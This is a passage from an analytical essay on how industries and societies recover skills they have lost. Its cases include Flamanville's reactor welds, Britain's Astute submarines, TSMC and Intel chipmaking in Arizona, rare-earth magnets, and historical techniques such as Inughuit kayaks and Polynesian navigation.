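Folz found that most of the organisations involved had lost skills, partly because experienced specialists had retired and partly because those who remained had not used what they knew. Work on France's existing reactors, including major inspections every ten years, had not prevented this.

Welding is his clearest example. The polar crane, which runs around the top of the reactor building, rests on brackets. Inspectors had passed the brackets' welds, but in 2012 the welds turned out to be full of defects. A different company had to design and make new brackets that were easier to weld, and the project lost more than a year. The builders changed the part to suit the welders they had, which was substitution on a small scale. The original welds were ordinary, so it is hard to blame the defects on a new reactor design or new nuclear rules.

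The nuclear welds were faulty too. In November 2010 Areva, which supplied the reactor, found defects in 80% of the welds that attach fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel, and it didn't finish the repairs until 2015. In early 2017 it came to light that welds made on the main steam pipes between 2013 and 2016 fell short of the required quality. The companies could repair about fifty of them fairly easily, but eight were in places where the pipes pass through the walls of the containment building. EDF first proposed to leave these eight as they were, and later to repair them after the reactor had started, but the nuclear safety authority rejected both proposals. *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, the Assemblée nationale's report on a parliamentary hearing, also attributes the faulty welds partly to a loss of industrial skill.

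People other than welders had lost skills as well. EDF's design offices issued specifications that nobody could meet, such as how flat the reactor's foundation slab had to be. A factory at Chalon-Saint-Marcel that makes reactor components had had too little work for so long that its know-how had badly deteriorated. Inspectors had so much paperwork that they lost sight of the manual work they were supposed to check. Folz also describes people who missed early signs of trouble, probably because they were inexperienced or in a hurry. Detailed instructions wouldn't have helped them much, because they didn't know which information was important.

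### How much of the overrun came from lost skill?

EDF tried to break down the overrun by cause when the expected cost was about €10.5 billion, separately for supplier contracts and for engineering. The last column below combines the two, weighted by size. It is approximate because the original figures mix prices from different years.

| Cause of extra cost | Contracts | Engineering | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
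| More materials and work than planned | 35% | 27% | 33% |
| Regulation | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Delays | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind difficulties | 38% | 9% | 31% |

Lost skill explains little of the first row. The EPR needed 1.8 times as much concrete as its predecessor, and experienced builders would have had to pour it too. Better estimators might have foreseen the extra work, but that would have raised the planned cost without reducing the final one.

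So lost skill can explain little more than the delays and mishaps, which make up about 53% of the overrun. The estimate later grew by another €1.9 billion, which Folz attributes very largely to the same two causes. Including all of that increase would raise their share to about 63%. The share due to lost skill must be smaller, because any new design has early problems and some delays had nothing to do with skill. For example, work stopped for two months after a fatal accident in 2011.

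Taishan provides a separate check because it used the same design as Flamanville, but in a country that had been starting reactors regularly for about twenty years. China also had several other sites active at the same time, so it had plenty of qualified welders. Even so, Taishan took about twice as long as planned. Flamanville was running at least 126 months behind its plan. At Taishan's pace, it would have been 56 months behind. That leaves 70 months, a little over half of the delay, to be explained by lost skill and everything else that differed between the two sites.

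The Chinese project did differ in many ways. It started two years after Flamanville and four years after Olkiluoto, so its builders could learn from the mistakes at both. They had a roomier site, a different regulator, and managers and engineers who worked on site from the beginning. At Flamanville, many of the people in charge worked elsewhere, and EDF didn't appoint a full-time project director until 2015. EDF had also barely begun the detailed drawings when it launched the project. Its estimate of the engineering work rose from 5 million hours to about 22 million, and the design went through some 4,500 changes.

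It is hard to say whether this counts as bad management or lost skill. Folz thinks EDF had lost some of its ability to run a big project, but he also says the company ignored good practice in other industries. It could have hired people who knew that practice, as it eventually did.

Regulation and skill are just as hard to separate. France issued new rules for nuclear pressure equipment in December 2005, but the authorities and manufacturers disagreed for years about what the rules meant. Areva had the steel for the reactor vessel's lid forged in 2006 but didn't agree with the regulator on how to test it until 2011. The tests then found too much carbon in parts of the steel, and the companies had to carry out about 1,700 tests and measurements to show that it was still strong enough. The rules made the process much longer, but they didn't cause the excess carbon.

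The delays from faulty welds suggest a lower limit for the delay caused by lost skill. Faulty welds on the crane brackets delayed the reactor by more than a year. In July 2019, a month after the safety authority insisted on repairs to the eight steam pipe welds, EDF postponed the reactor's start by about three years. Together, these problems account for roughly four years of a delay of more than ten. If most of the faulty welding came from lost skill, lost skill explains perhaps a third to a half of the total delay. This estimate is rough because the steam pipe welds had to meet an unusually high standard, which the companies may have failed to plan for.

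Even the full overrun at Flamanville is much smaller than the standard model of organisational forgetting would predict. At the rates Benkard estimated for aircraft, eight idle years would raise the labour needed for each unit about twelvefold. Flamanville cost three to four times what EDF had estimated by extrapolating from its previous reactors, and lost skill explains only part of the overrun. Maintaining the old reactors may have preserved more skill than Folz's bleak account suggests.

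### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain lost much of its ability to build nuclear submarines even though the shipyard that built them stayed open. The yard, at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England, had built 23 in about three decades. In February 1993 it laid the keel of the last Vanguard-class submarine, the type that carries Britain's nuclear missiles. It didn't start another submarine until January 2001, when it laid the keel of HMS Astute, the first of a new class of attack submarines. RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence in 2011.

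Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers left too. The yard took on surface ships to fill the time, which kept some people in work, but they learned little about submarines from it. The yard also had to split its remaining designers between Astute and two surface ship projects. The ministry had meant to save money by reusing equipment from earlier submarines, but much of it was no longer available because the suppliers had left the business. Nobody at Barrow had tested the first submarine of a new class for about 17 years.

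Some of the surviving know-how hindered the work. Barrow's craftsmen were used to drawings with little detail and relied on experience to decide how to build what was in them. The new computer-aided drawings specified the steps, which caused confusion and delay until the workers and designers adapted to each other. Foreign yards had also improved their methods during the gap, so Barrow would have been behind even if it had perfectly recovered its old skills. Its pipes were at most two metres long, because workers couldn't carry longer ones down into the hull, so the submarines needed a great many welds. American yards fitted out large sections before joining them together.

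By 2009 the first submarine was 57 months late and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price, according to National Audit Office figures that RAND cites.

RAND doesn't divide this overrun by cause, and the contract would probably have caused trouble even in a fully skilled yard. The ministry chose GEC Marconi, an electronics company that had never designed a submarine, mainly because its bid was innovative and cheap. The ministry then bargained the price below its own estimate, and the sum set aside for unexpected problems fell from £451 million to £133 million. That £318 million reduction equals almost a quarter of the eventual overrun.

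The ministry also handed over responsibility for the design and cut its team at the shipyard from about 50 people to four. It paid the company partly for the amount of pipe and cable it installed, so workers installed them before the designers had finished and later had to rip them out. Ministers had cut the supervisors to save money, not because anyone had forgotten how to supervise, but the cuts removed experienced staff who might have warned them that the price was unrealistically low.

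The overrun therefore can't measure lost skill. The best evidence of the loss is what the yard needed in order to recover.

### Help from Electric Boat

In 2003 the ministry turned to General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. The United States had gone ahead with its expensive Seawolf class after the Cold War, while Britain scaled back its plans, so Electric Boat still had people who had recently designed and built submarines. It assigned about 100 designers and managers to Astute. Around a dozen worked at Barrow and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link.

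They adapted the design software, which the ministry had expected to save money without modification, and helped produce the detailed drawings. They taught the yard to fit out hull sections upright, which was easier than fitting them out on their sides. They also helped set up a master schedule so that managers could finally see how late they were. An Electric Boat employee eventually took charge of the project at Barrow.

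After that the design began to make progress, but it's difficult to say how much the Americans contributed, because in the same year the ministry renegotiated the contract, put more money in and started sending its own staff back to the yard. RAND credits all of these changes, together with the contractor's growing experience. Still, the visitors clearly supplied knowledge that Barrow didn't have. Laboratories learned to build Collins's laser through similar visits on a much smaller scale. Barrow's arrangement depended on another country having kept its builders at work.

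A U.S. Naval Institute article (2012) warns that skills in designing, building, testing and managing submarines fade unless people deliberately record and reuse what they have learned.

France also got help from China. Work on the reactors at Taishan had moved ahead of work at Flamanville, so Flamanville's engineers could learn from Taishan's tests. If China had also stopped building reactors, the French would have had to work through their own tests without a recent example.

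### Did the ability come back?

Britain can build submarines again. HMS Astute joined the Royal Navy in August 2010, and five submarines of its class are now in service. But Britain does not seem to have recovered its old pace of building, and the later submarines have been disappointing.

Astute left for its naval base almost nine years after workers laid its keel. The sixth submarine, HMS Agamemnon, first sailed in September 2026, more than 13 years after its keel was laid, according to Centrum.cz's *Royal Navy a ponorka HMS Agamemnon*. The ministry had expected it to be in service in 2022. The seventh and last, HMS Achilles, was due to enter service in late 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK pledges to double nuclear attack submarine force* (2025), but workers at Barrow were still building it in late November 2026.

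Finishing the first submarine didn't restore the yard's old rate of production. If relearning the trade had been the only problem, the sixth submarine should have been quicker to build than the first. But build times also depend on money and space. A fire broke out in Barrow's main construction hall in 2024, and the yard builds the next class of missile submarines in the same hall, so the slow pace doesn't prove that the workers still lack skill.

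Britain has also had trouble maintaining its submarines, which requires skilled people just as building them does. In June 2026 none of the five operational submarines was available to deploy, according to a Daily Telegraph report cited in Fakti.bg's *British Navy risks being left without attack submarines*, which attributes this to long repairs and a lack of infrastructure. In November the government signed a contract worth about £8 billion with the engineering company Babcock to get submarines out of dock faster. In *Major £8 billion investment to upgrade UK nuclear submarine availability*, the Ministry of Defence promises around 2,500 places for apprentices and graduates.

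Hinkley Point is a test of whether EDF's experience at Flamanville carried over to its next project in Europe. Its first reactor is forecast to take 11 to 12 years, down from more than 15 at Flamanville. But each reactor is now expected to cost £17.5 billion in 2015 prices, compared with €12.4 billion for Flamanville, and a pound was worth more than a euro. The comparison isn't exact, because EDF's figure for Flamanville leaves out interest and some of the owner's costs. The pandemic also added about £500 million to Hinkley Point's costs by early 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF revises Hinkley Point C schedule and costs*.

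Even so, a company that had recovered its skills would be expected to do better on price. One likely reason EDF hasn't is that many of the companies and workers at Hinkley were new to the job, even though EDF could bring managers and drawings from France. Building's *First British nuclear reactor for generation won't be operational until 2030* describes Hinkley as the first nuclear power plant built in Britain since the 1990s. The most recent delay comes from installing electrical and mechanical equipment, according to Construction Management's *Hinkley Point C hit by delay and cost hike*, and not from the concrete work, which workers on the project have had years to practise.

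Building a second reactor on the same site doesn't guarantee faster work either. The second Taishan reactor took three months longer than the first. However, Folz explains that its builders lent parts to the first reactor whenever it was missing something, and he considers building in pairs an advantage.

An industry that has stopped for a decade or two can make the product again in its first project, usually with help from people who never stopped, but its second project can still be slow and expensive. Both countries could wait because France had spare power stations and Britain still had its older submarines. Under the time limit set out at the start, *R* was several times longer than planned, but *E* was even longer.

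### The price of avoiding a gap

RAND leaves open the option of a gap, but advises governments to estimate what it will cost, include that in the budget and schedule of the next programme, and compare it with the cost of keeping people at work. Before Astute, the ministry had neither planned for the cost of the gap nor made that comparison.

An earlier RAND study, *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005), had advised the ministry to fix the timing of future orders as soon as possible and keep a core of about 200 designers through the quiet periods. Some specialties needed only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering each needed about two dozen. The best way to keep them in practice was to start designing another class. Otherwise, they could improve the Astute design, work on ideas for future submarines,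 design unmanned vessels or diesel submarines for export, or collaborate with the Americans.

As a made-up example, keeping 200 designers through an eight-year gap at £100,000 each a year would cost £160 million, which would save money if it prevented more than about an eighth of the Astute overrun. But keeping the designers would not have kept the welders in practice or the suppliers in business. For that, the yard needs regular orders, and RAND modelled intervals of 18 to 36 months.

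Folz similarly recommends a stable, long-term programme of reactor building, to give suppliers a reason to invest. Some of Flamanville's suppliers had been reluctant to hire people or buy equipment because they saw no further contracts coming.

In 2005 the plan was for the second and third Astute submarines to follow at 18-month intervals. The first six were commissioned an average of about three years apart. In 2025 the government again promised a submarine every 18 months, this time for Astute's replacement, which it is developing with Australia and the United States. Matthew Savill, a defence analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), said this would take significant investment in people and buildings at Barrow.

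The government has since set aside £6 billion to expand the yard, the reactor factory and their suppliers, according to Geekweek's *Brytyjczycy chcą podwoić produkcję nowych okrętów podwodnych*. The government plans to cut the first steel in 2027, but it may not decide how many submarines to order until 2028. Until it decides, suppliers will have to hire and train people without knowing how long the work will last.

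## Can an industry that moved abroad be rebuilt at home?

When an industry moves abroad, the knowledge survives because people there still do the work. A country that wants the industry back doesn't have to reinvent anything if it can get those people to teach. But it may also have lost its own suppliers, training courses and engineers. The United States is trying to rebuild two such industries. The leading foreign manufacturer of advanced computer chips agreed to build factories there, but China has most of the expertise in rare-earth magnets and restricts the export of that expertise.

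### The industrial commons

Pisano and Shih (2009), in *Restoring American Competitiveness*, named the industrial commons after the shared grazing land that villagers once depended on. Shih told Harvard Magazine that companies had let capabilities go because they didn't matter to each company at the time, but that those capabilities later proved critical for new technologies.

The decline starts when one company moves production abroad to save money and competition pushes its rivals to follow. As jobs disappear, experienced people leave the region and students choose other fields. Local colleges also drop some of their training courses, according to Big Think's summary of the argument. Eventually suppliers have too little work to stay in business. Process engineering, the work of improving how a factory makes its product, is lost too, because it depends on daily contact with production. Companies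 then struggle to develop the next generation of processes, and later the products that need them.

Notebook computers show how this can happen in small steps. In the late 1980s American computer companies began paying contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble circuit boards. This looked safe, since the Americans kept the designs and gained no advantage over their rivals by assembling boards themselves. But the contractors earned little from it, so they persuaded their customers to let them assemble more of the computer, and then all of it. Many of the parts already came from Asia, so the contractors took over buying them too. Next they took on the detailed engineering, working from American concepts. By 2009 they designed and made nearly all Windows notebooks.

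The loss also spread to carmakers. Consumer electronics drove most of the progress in rechargeable batteries, so when American companies largely gave up consumer electronics, battery research and production moved to Asia too. As a result, General Motors had to go to South Korea for the lithium-ion battery in the Chevrolet Volt, a hybrid car.

Pisano and Shih describe cases and don't measure how often this happens. One of their warnings has also held up badly. They argued that a country without advanced manufacturing would lose its ability to innovate, and doubted that Apple could keep its design work in the United States for long. Apple still designs its products there, and Nvidia became the leading designer of AI chips without owning a chip factory. Chip design may be one of the few fields where, as they acknowledge, designers can work far from production.

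Their account of production itself is more convincing. They had heard managers say they could always bring work back if outsourcing it went wrong, and replied that the suppliers might be gone by then. Chipmaking is a good test of this because American governments and companies have spent so much to bring it back.

### TSMC in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, for companies that design chips but don't manufacture them. In 2020 it announced plans to open a factory in Arizona in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the opening to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The factory started in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised schedule, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges*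 (2026).

Taiwanese staff did much of the early work. In 2024, about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees had reportedly come from Taiwan. TSMC also sent American recruits to Taiwan, many of them for a year or more, to learn in factories that were already running.

The main test of a chip factory is its yield, the share of the chips it makes that are usable. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July 2026 that yields in Arizona were "as good as" those at the company's flagship factory in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the Arizona business made a $514 million profit in 2025, its first full year of mass production, which would have been difficult with poor yields.

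Chip factories cost much more in the United States than in Taiwan. RecentlyHeard's *TSMC Is Accelerating Arizona Fab Buildout To Capitalize On AI Demand* (2026), a copy of a CNBC interview with Huang, puts the cost of building one at four to five times the Taiwanese cost. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of TSMC's October results call, reports that overseas factories will lower the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in later years. TSMC can easily afford this because its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, but a less profitable company might not have built in the United States. Wages and regulations also raise American costs, so these figures don't measure the cost of lost know-how.

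TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but most of what this will pay for doesn't exist yet. The table draws on The Korea Times, NOWnews, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026). A smaller number of nanometres (nm) means a newer process.

| Arizona plant | Process | Latest stage reported in 2026 | Next step |
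| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First factory | 4 nm | In mass production since late 2024 | Raising output |
| Second factory | 3 nm | Installing equipment | Mass production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm and newer | Under construction | Equipment from September 2027 |
| Fourth factory | 2 nm and newer | Preparing the site | Construction |
| First advanced packaging plant | – | Preparatory work | Mass production around 2028 |

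TSMC describes the second factory as slightly ahead of schedule, but it originally planned to open it in 2026.

Advanced packaging joins several chips into a single unit, and the most powerful AI processors need it. TSMC makes chips for these processors in Arizona, but until it opens its packaging plant, it has to send the chips abroad for packaging, mainly to Taiwan.

Arizona will also stay behind Taiwan on the newest processes. TSMC began mass production at 2 nm in Taiwan in late 2025, nearly two years before it expects to start at 3 nm in Arizona. Huang says the lag is deliberate, because a new process needs very close collaboration between researchers and the people running the factory. He said a new process "has to be in Taiwan", and that TSMC can consider moving it overseas once it is stable. Pisano and Shih made the same point about process engineering, though they were writing about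 what a country loses when production leaves.

The network of suppliers and workers around the factory is also thin. In the third quarter of 2025, a power failure at a gas supplier stopped production for several hours. MForum.ru, a Russian trade site, reports that TSMC had to scrap several thousand wafers and that the factory's quarterly profit fell by 99%. In May 2026, the head of Taiwan's National Development Council told reporters that TSMC was short of workers and had trouble getting visas for people from overseas. He said TSMC also hoped that Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment would follow it to the United States, but that this would require changes to regulations.

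### Intel's attempt to catch up

Intel, the largest American chipmaker, led the industry for decades and then fell behind TSMC in the late 2010s. It is trying to catch up by relying on its own engineers. Intel never stopped making chips, so it didn't lose its expertise completely, but its effort shows how an industry can try to recover without bringing in a foreign company to run its factories.

Intel's newest process in production, 18A, introduced a new kind of transistor and moved the power supply to the back of the wafer. Intel had done neither before in mass production. When Lip-Bu Tan took over as chief executive in March 2025, yields were low and unpredictable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026), and he considered keeping the process for Intel's own products.

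In November 2025 an Intel executive said that yields were improving at about 7% a month, the industry average, according to HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength* (2025). If that means each month's yield is 7% higher than the last, yields would double in about ten months. In March 2026 some wafers were still producing far fewer good chips than others, and Intel didn't expect to reach industry-standard yields before 2027.

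Outside analysts were more positive by July. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026) cites a research firm's estimate that Intel was making about 30,000 wafers a month in Arizona and Oregon and had resolved its yield problems. In November Tan said on stage at a conference that the yield was about 70% and that Intel had signed its first outside customer for the process. But ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) points out that Intel didn't name the customer or disclose the size of the deal. The customer may be Microsoft, which had already agreed in 2025 to use the process, according to trade reports.

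Intel's next process, 14A, looks more promising. Intel's finance chief said in August that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any Intel process since the early 2010s, according to International Business Times' *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026). Better inspection equipment makes the comparison with older processes less certain. *Intel Aktie*, a German article for investors, reports that Intel wants to match TSMC's technology in its own chips by the end of 2027 or in 2028.

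TSMC took about four and a half years from announcing its Arizona factory to start mass production there, and it matched its Taiwanese yields within another two years. Intel has spent five years on its turnaround and still has to prove itself to outside customers. The comparison favours bringing in teachers from abroad, but it isn't entirely fair, because TSMC copied a process that already worked while Intel had to invent one. If Intel succeeds, the United States will also have people who can develop the next process, whereas TSMC keeps most of that work in Taiwan.

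### What the CHIPS Act bought

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip factories in the United States, and gave them a tax credit on their investment. The government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and Intel up to about $7.9 billion, which it would pay as they met milestones. In August 2025 the government converted the unpaid part of Intel's award, along with other money it had promised Intel, into a stake of about 10% in the company.

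It is hard to say how much of the new production the Act caused. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory two years before Congress passed the law, though it may have expected subsidies. Its grant equals about a tenth of the $65 billion it planned to spend on its first three factories, and about 2.5% of the $265 billion it now plans to spend. TSMC also had other reasons to expand in the United States. Most of its large customers are American and want chips from nearby, and President Trump had accused Taiwan of stealing the American chip business.

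The grants probably did more for TSMC's first factories in Arizona than for its later ones, because at first the company didn't know whether it could make chips there profitably. The Act's effect on know-how is even less certain. Factories and wafers can be counted, but finding out how much engineers had learned would require following them through their careers.

### Rare-earth magnets

TSMC was willing to teach, but most of the people who know how to make rare-earth magnets are in China, and their government doesn't want them to teach others. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong permanent magnets in electric cars, drones and missiles. To make a magnet, companies mine the ore, separate the metals from each other, turn them into pure metal and alloys, and press and heat the alloy powder (sintering). The United States was the leading producer of rare earths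 until the 1990s, when costs and environmental concerns pushed the industry abroad.

China restricts exports of both rare earths and the technology for processing them. In 2023 it banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets, having already restricted the technology for separating the metals. ChinaTechNews' *China Fires Up Advanced Magnet Fortress as Pentagon Ban Looms* (2026) reports that China restricts exports of 12 medium and heavy rare earths, and that its rare-earth exports were 18.2% lower in August 2026 than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's *Companies at core of US push to break China's rare-earth grip* (2026) reports that China has also put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies central to the American effort, on its export control list.

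The rest of the world still makes far fewer rare earth magnets than China. In The Korea Times' *EMAT seeks to reduce reliance on Chinese rare earth magnets* (2026), Frank Moon, the head of the magnet maker EMAT, says that the world makes nearly 360,000 tons of sintered magnets a year. Only about 14,000 tons, or 4%, come from outside China, and Japanese companies make most of those. American and European production is therefore tiny, although Neo Performance Materials opened a magnet plant in Estonia in September 2025. One new factory in Fujian, China, which began trial production in September 2026, can make 5,000 tons a year, more than a third of what the rest of the world makes.

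Money isn't the main shortage in rebuilding America's rare-earth industry. According to VOA's *US races to build rare earth supply chain as China tightens controls* (2026), the American government put $7.6 billion into rare-earth and magnet projects between 2025 and June 2026, more than four times what it had spent in the previous five years, not counting the shares it bought in companies. It paid another $400 million for 15% of MP Materials and promised to buy the entire output of the company's second magnet plant for ten years. That promise fits Pisano and Shih's finding that government support for new technology worked best when the government was itself a customer with a pressing need. It also guarantees the plant a buyer, while other magnet makers still face weak demand at home, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad*, even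 as companies plan or build more than $5.8 billion of American projects.

Analysts generally think a supply chain largely independent of China would take five to ten years to build. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, said in September 2026 that the United States could make all the magnets it needs within six to 18 months, which seems very unlikely. Tang, Funk and Ngowi visited Phoenix Tailings for *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (2026). The small company separates rare earths and turns them into metal, the stage where China's lead is greatest. Even with a $500 million loan from the Pentagon, it needs 14 to 18 months just to build its next factory.

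Japan has been working on this the longest. It got 92% of its rare earths from China in 2010 and now gets less than 60%, according to a Taiwanese researcher interviewed by VOA. That drop took about 16 years, even though Japan had never stopped making magnets. Japan also had to find new sources of ore, so know-how wasn't the only obstacle.

Manufacturers may eventually get around the restrictions by using other materials. The American company Niron makes magnets from iron and nitrogen, without rare earths. *Niron Magnetics to Build US$1.8 Billion Alabama Plant* (Liguid, 2026) reports that the company plans to open a plant in 2027 that can make up to 1,500 tons a year, and to start production at a 10,000-ton plant in 2029. Niron was founded in 2013, so if it keeps to this plan, it will have taken 16 years to reach high-volume production.

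### A factory or a commons?

Money and imported teachers restored the production of advanced chips in Arizona in less than five years. This is strong evidence for optimism, since few products are harder to make. But a factory is only part of an industrial commons, and TSMC's research, its newest processes and many of its suppliers are still in Taiwan. If Taiwanese help stopped, the Americans in Arizona might be able to keep making 4 nm chips but would have trouble moving to the next generation, though nobody has tested this.

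TSMC is discussing a possible role in Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, and its chief executive insists that TSMC must run any plant it takes part in. The United States therefore gets the chips, but a foreign company employs most of the people who learn to make them.

Engineers whom TSMC trained can take some of their skill to an American company without moving house, though, because Intel makes 18A chips in the Phoenix area. Pisano and Shih cite research showing that knowledge spreads between companies mainly when people change jobs, and that most people who change jobs stay in the same area. An industrial commons could grow this way over ten or twenty years. The sceptics are right that this hasn't happened yet, but they have less reason to rule it out.

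In all these cases, someone was still doing the work. TSMC could send its own staff, and Intel's engineers had never stopped making chips. The company that became EMAT got its expertise by buying four Korean firms, each with more than ten years in business. EMAT now plans to make 10,000 tons of magnets a year in South Korea. Britain's submarine builders relied on Americans who had kept designing submarines. Where the main holders of the knowledge refused to share it, as with magnets, progress has been much slower, even with a lot of money.

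A country that hands skilled work to AI could recover the expertise in the same way if people in another country still did that work. But if every country adopts the same systems at about the same time, there may be no foreign experts to hire. A country that kept even a few thousand practitioners would then have expertise that all the others needed, and it could teach them, charge them heavily or, like China, refuse.

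## How were techniques lost in earlier centuries recovered?

Chipmakers and submarine builders could get help from people abroad who still did the work. In earlier centuries, some societies lost a technique so completely that nobody within reach could teach it, but several recovered it. Some learned from neighbours or a last practitioner, others worked from old objects and texts, and a few reinvented part of what they needed. Other societies went without the technique until something else replaced it. The dates in the table are approximate, and historians dispute some of them.

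| Technique | Last used | Regained | Gap | Main route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kayaks and bows in north-west Greenland | Before 1818 | 1860s | At least 45 years | Neighbours |
| Navigation between Hawaii and Tahiti | By about 1400 | 1976–1980 | Nearly 600 years | A practitioner from elsewhere |
| Roman concrete | Fifth century or later | 1500s or 1756 | Up to 1,300 years | Texts and experiments |
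| Damascus steel | 1750 to early 1800s | 1990s | About 200 years | Surviving blades |
| Dhaka muslin | 1800s | About 2020, in part | 150–200 years | Old cloth and plants |
| Writing in Greece | About 1200 BCE | 700s BCE | More than 400 years | A borrowed alphabet |
| Greek fire | By about 1200 | Never securely | Over 800 years | Replaced by gunpowder |
| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | Early 400s | About 700 | About 300 years | Revived trade and contact |

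These gaps don't measure the rebuilding time, *R*, because for most of those centuries nobody was trying to recover the techniques. Once people had a teacher and a reason to learn, some of them recovered a technique in only a few years.

### Kayaks from across the water

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, live in north-west Greenland. Their ancestors hunted at sea in kayaks, but in the 1850s the Inughuit had none. They also had no bows and no leisters, the pronged spears that other Inuit use to catch fish. They couldn't hunt the reindeer around them, and they caught few of the fish in their streams. Without kayaks, they could hunt sea animals only from the ice or the shore, so they had to kill enough in spring to last the summer.

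In the early 1860s about 16 people from Baffin Island, in Canada, joined the Inughuit. According to *Living in an oasis*, the journey of their leader, Qillarsuaq, seems to have begun with a killing in the 1840s, and he fled north after committing a second. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) quotes a migrant who told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 about teaching the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot with bows, spear salmon and give their snow houses a long entrance tunnel. The migrants adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than their own. Qillarsuaq left after about six years and many of the others went home too, but the Inughuit kept the skills.

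The usual explanation for the loss is an epidemic. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, date it to the 1820s and say it killed the older Inughuit who knew how to make kayaks and bows. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, which would have left few examples to copy. The survivors still remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them, and went without for about 40 years while their numbers fell.

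The date can't be right, because the Inughuit had already lost the kayak and the bow when the British explorer John Ross met them in 1818, according to both Hastrup and colleagues and LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*. An earlier epidemic may have caused the loss. But *Life around the North Water ecosystem* gives a different account, in which the Inughuit became isolated, their population shrank, and they stopped building things that needed wood "well before the 19th century".

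A sledge that Ross brought home shows how short of wood they were. Vitale and Grønnow (2024), in *Of Skin and Bones*, counted 89 pieces in it, nearly all whale and walrus bone, antler or ivory. Many had spare holes from earlier sledges, and one had probably been the head of a digging tool. Only three small pieces of the sledge itself were wood. With so little wood, its owner would have struggled to build a kayak even with perfect instructions.

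Whalers began trading wood to the Inughuit after 1818, but kayaks returned only when the migrants arrived. This suggests that the Inughuit lacked the knowledge as well as the wood, although wood may have remained scarce, since they were still using bone sledges in the 1850s. Snow houses are better evidence that they lacked knowledge, because an entrance tunnel keeps the heat in and needs only snow, yet the Inughuit had to learn to build one from the migrants.

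How long the Inughuit went without kayaks is also uncertain. In *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015) re-examined a kayak found north of Inughuit territory in 1921. Radiocarbon dates on its antler parts were surprisingly recent, and they argue that people in the region used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. If so, the Inughuit may have been without them for only two or three generations.

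The migrants taught their own version of the skills, so the first new kayaks were large and broad like those of Baffin Island. Over the next half century, the Inughuit changed them into something closer to the slim kayaks of West Greenland. The skills lasted even though the population was very small. Explorers counted 140 Inughuit in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s, and there were only some 250 by the time a trading station opened in 1910. The population model that Henrich, who co-wrote *The cultural niche*, devised for Tasmania would predict that a group this small would have trouble keeping such skills if it were alone, but by then the Inughuit had regular visitors.

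Boyd and colleagues also compare two expeditions to King William Island in Arctic Canada, where the Netsilik people had lived for almost a thousand years. Ice trapped the ships of the British explorer John Franklin there in 1846. His men had about two years to work out how to live off the land, and all of them died. The Norwegian Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to sew skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and survived. The comparison overstates the benefit of teaching a little, since Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. But it shows that *E*, the time people can hold out, may be too short for reinvention.

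### A navigator from Satawal

Polynesians settled Hawaii about a thousand years ago, and for some centuries canoes sailed between Hawaii and the islands around Tahiti, roughly 4,000 kilometres to the south. The voyages had probably stopped by about 1400. By the twentieth century no Hawaiian knew how to make the crossing without instruments. Some scholars doubted that anyone had ever done it on purpose. In the 1950s the New Zealand historian Andrew Sharp argued that people had reached the remotest islands largely by accident.

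In 1973 a group in Hawaii founded the Polynesian Voyaging Society, which built a double-hulled canoe, Hōkūleʻa. Nobody in Hawaii could navigate it by traditional methods, so the society turned to Mau Piailug of Satawal, a tiny Micronesian island thousands of kilometres to the west, where a few men still steered by stars, swells and birds. In 1976 he guided the canoe to Tahiti in about a month. Four years later Nainoa Thompson, a Hawaiian who had studied with him, navigated it there and back.

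An *R* of seven years is short after a gap of nearly six centuries. One teacher was enough to start with, because Thompson and others could then teach. Piailug was willing to teach outsiders partly because few young people on Satawal wanted to learn, so the Hawaiians may have started only a generation or two before it was too late.

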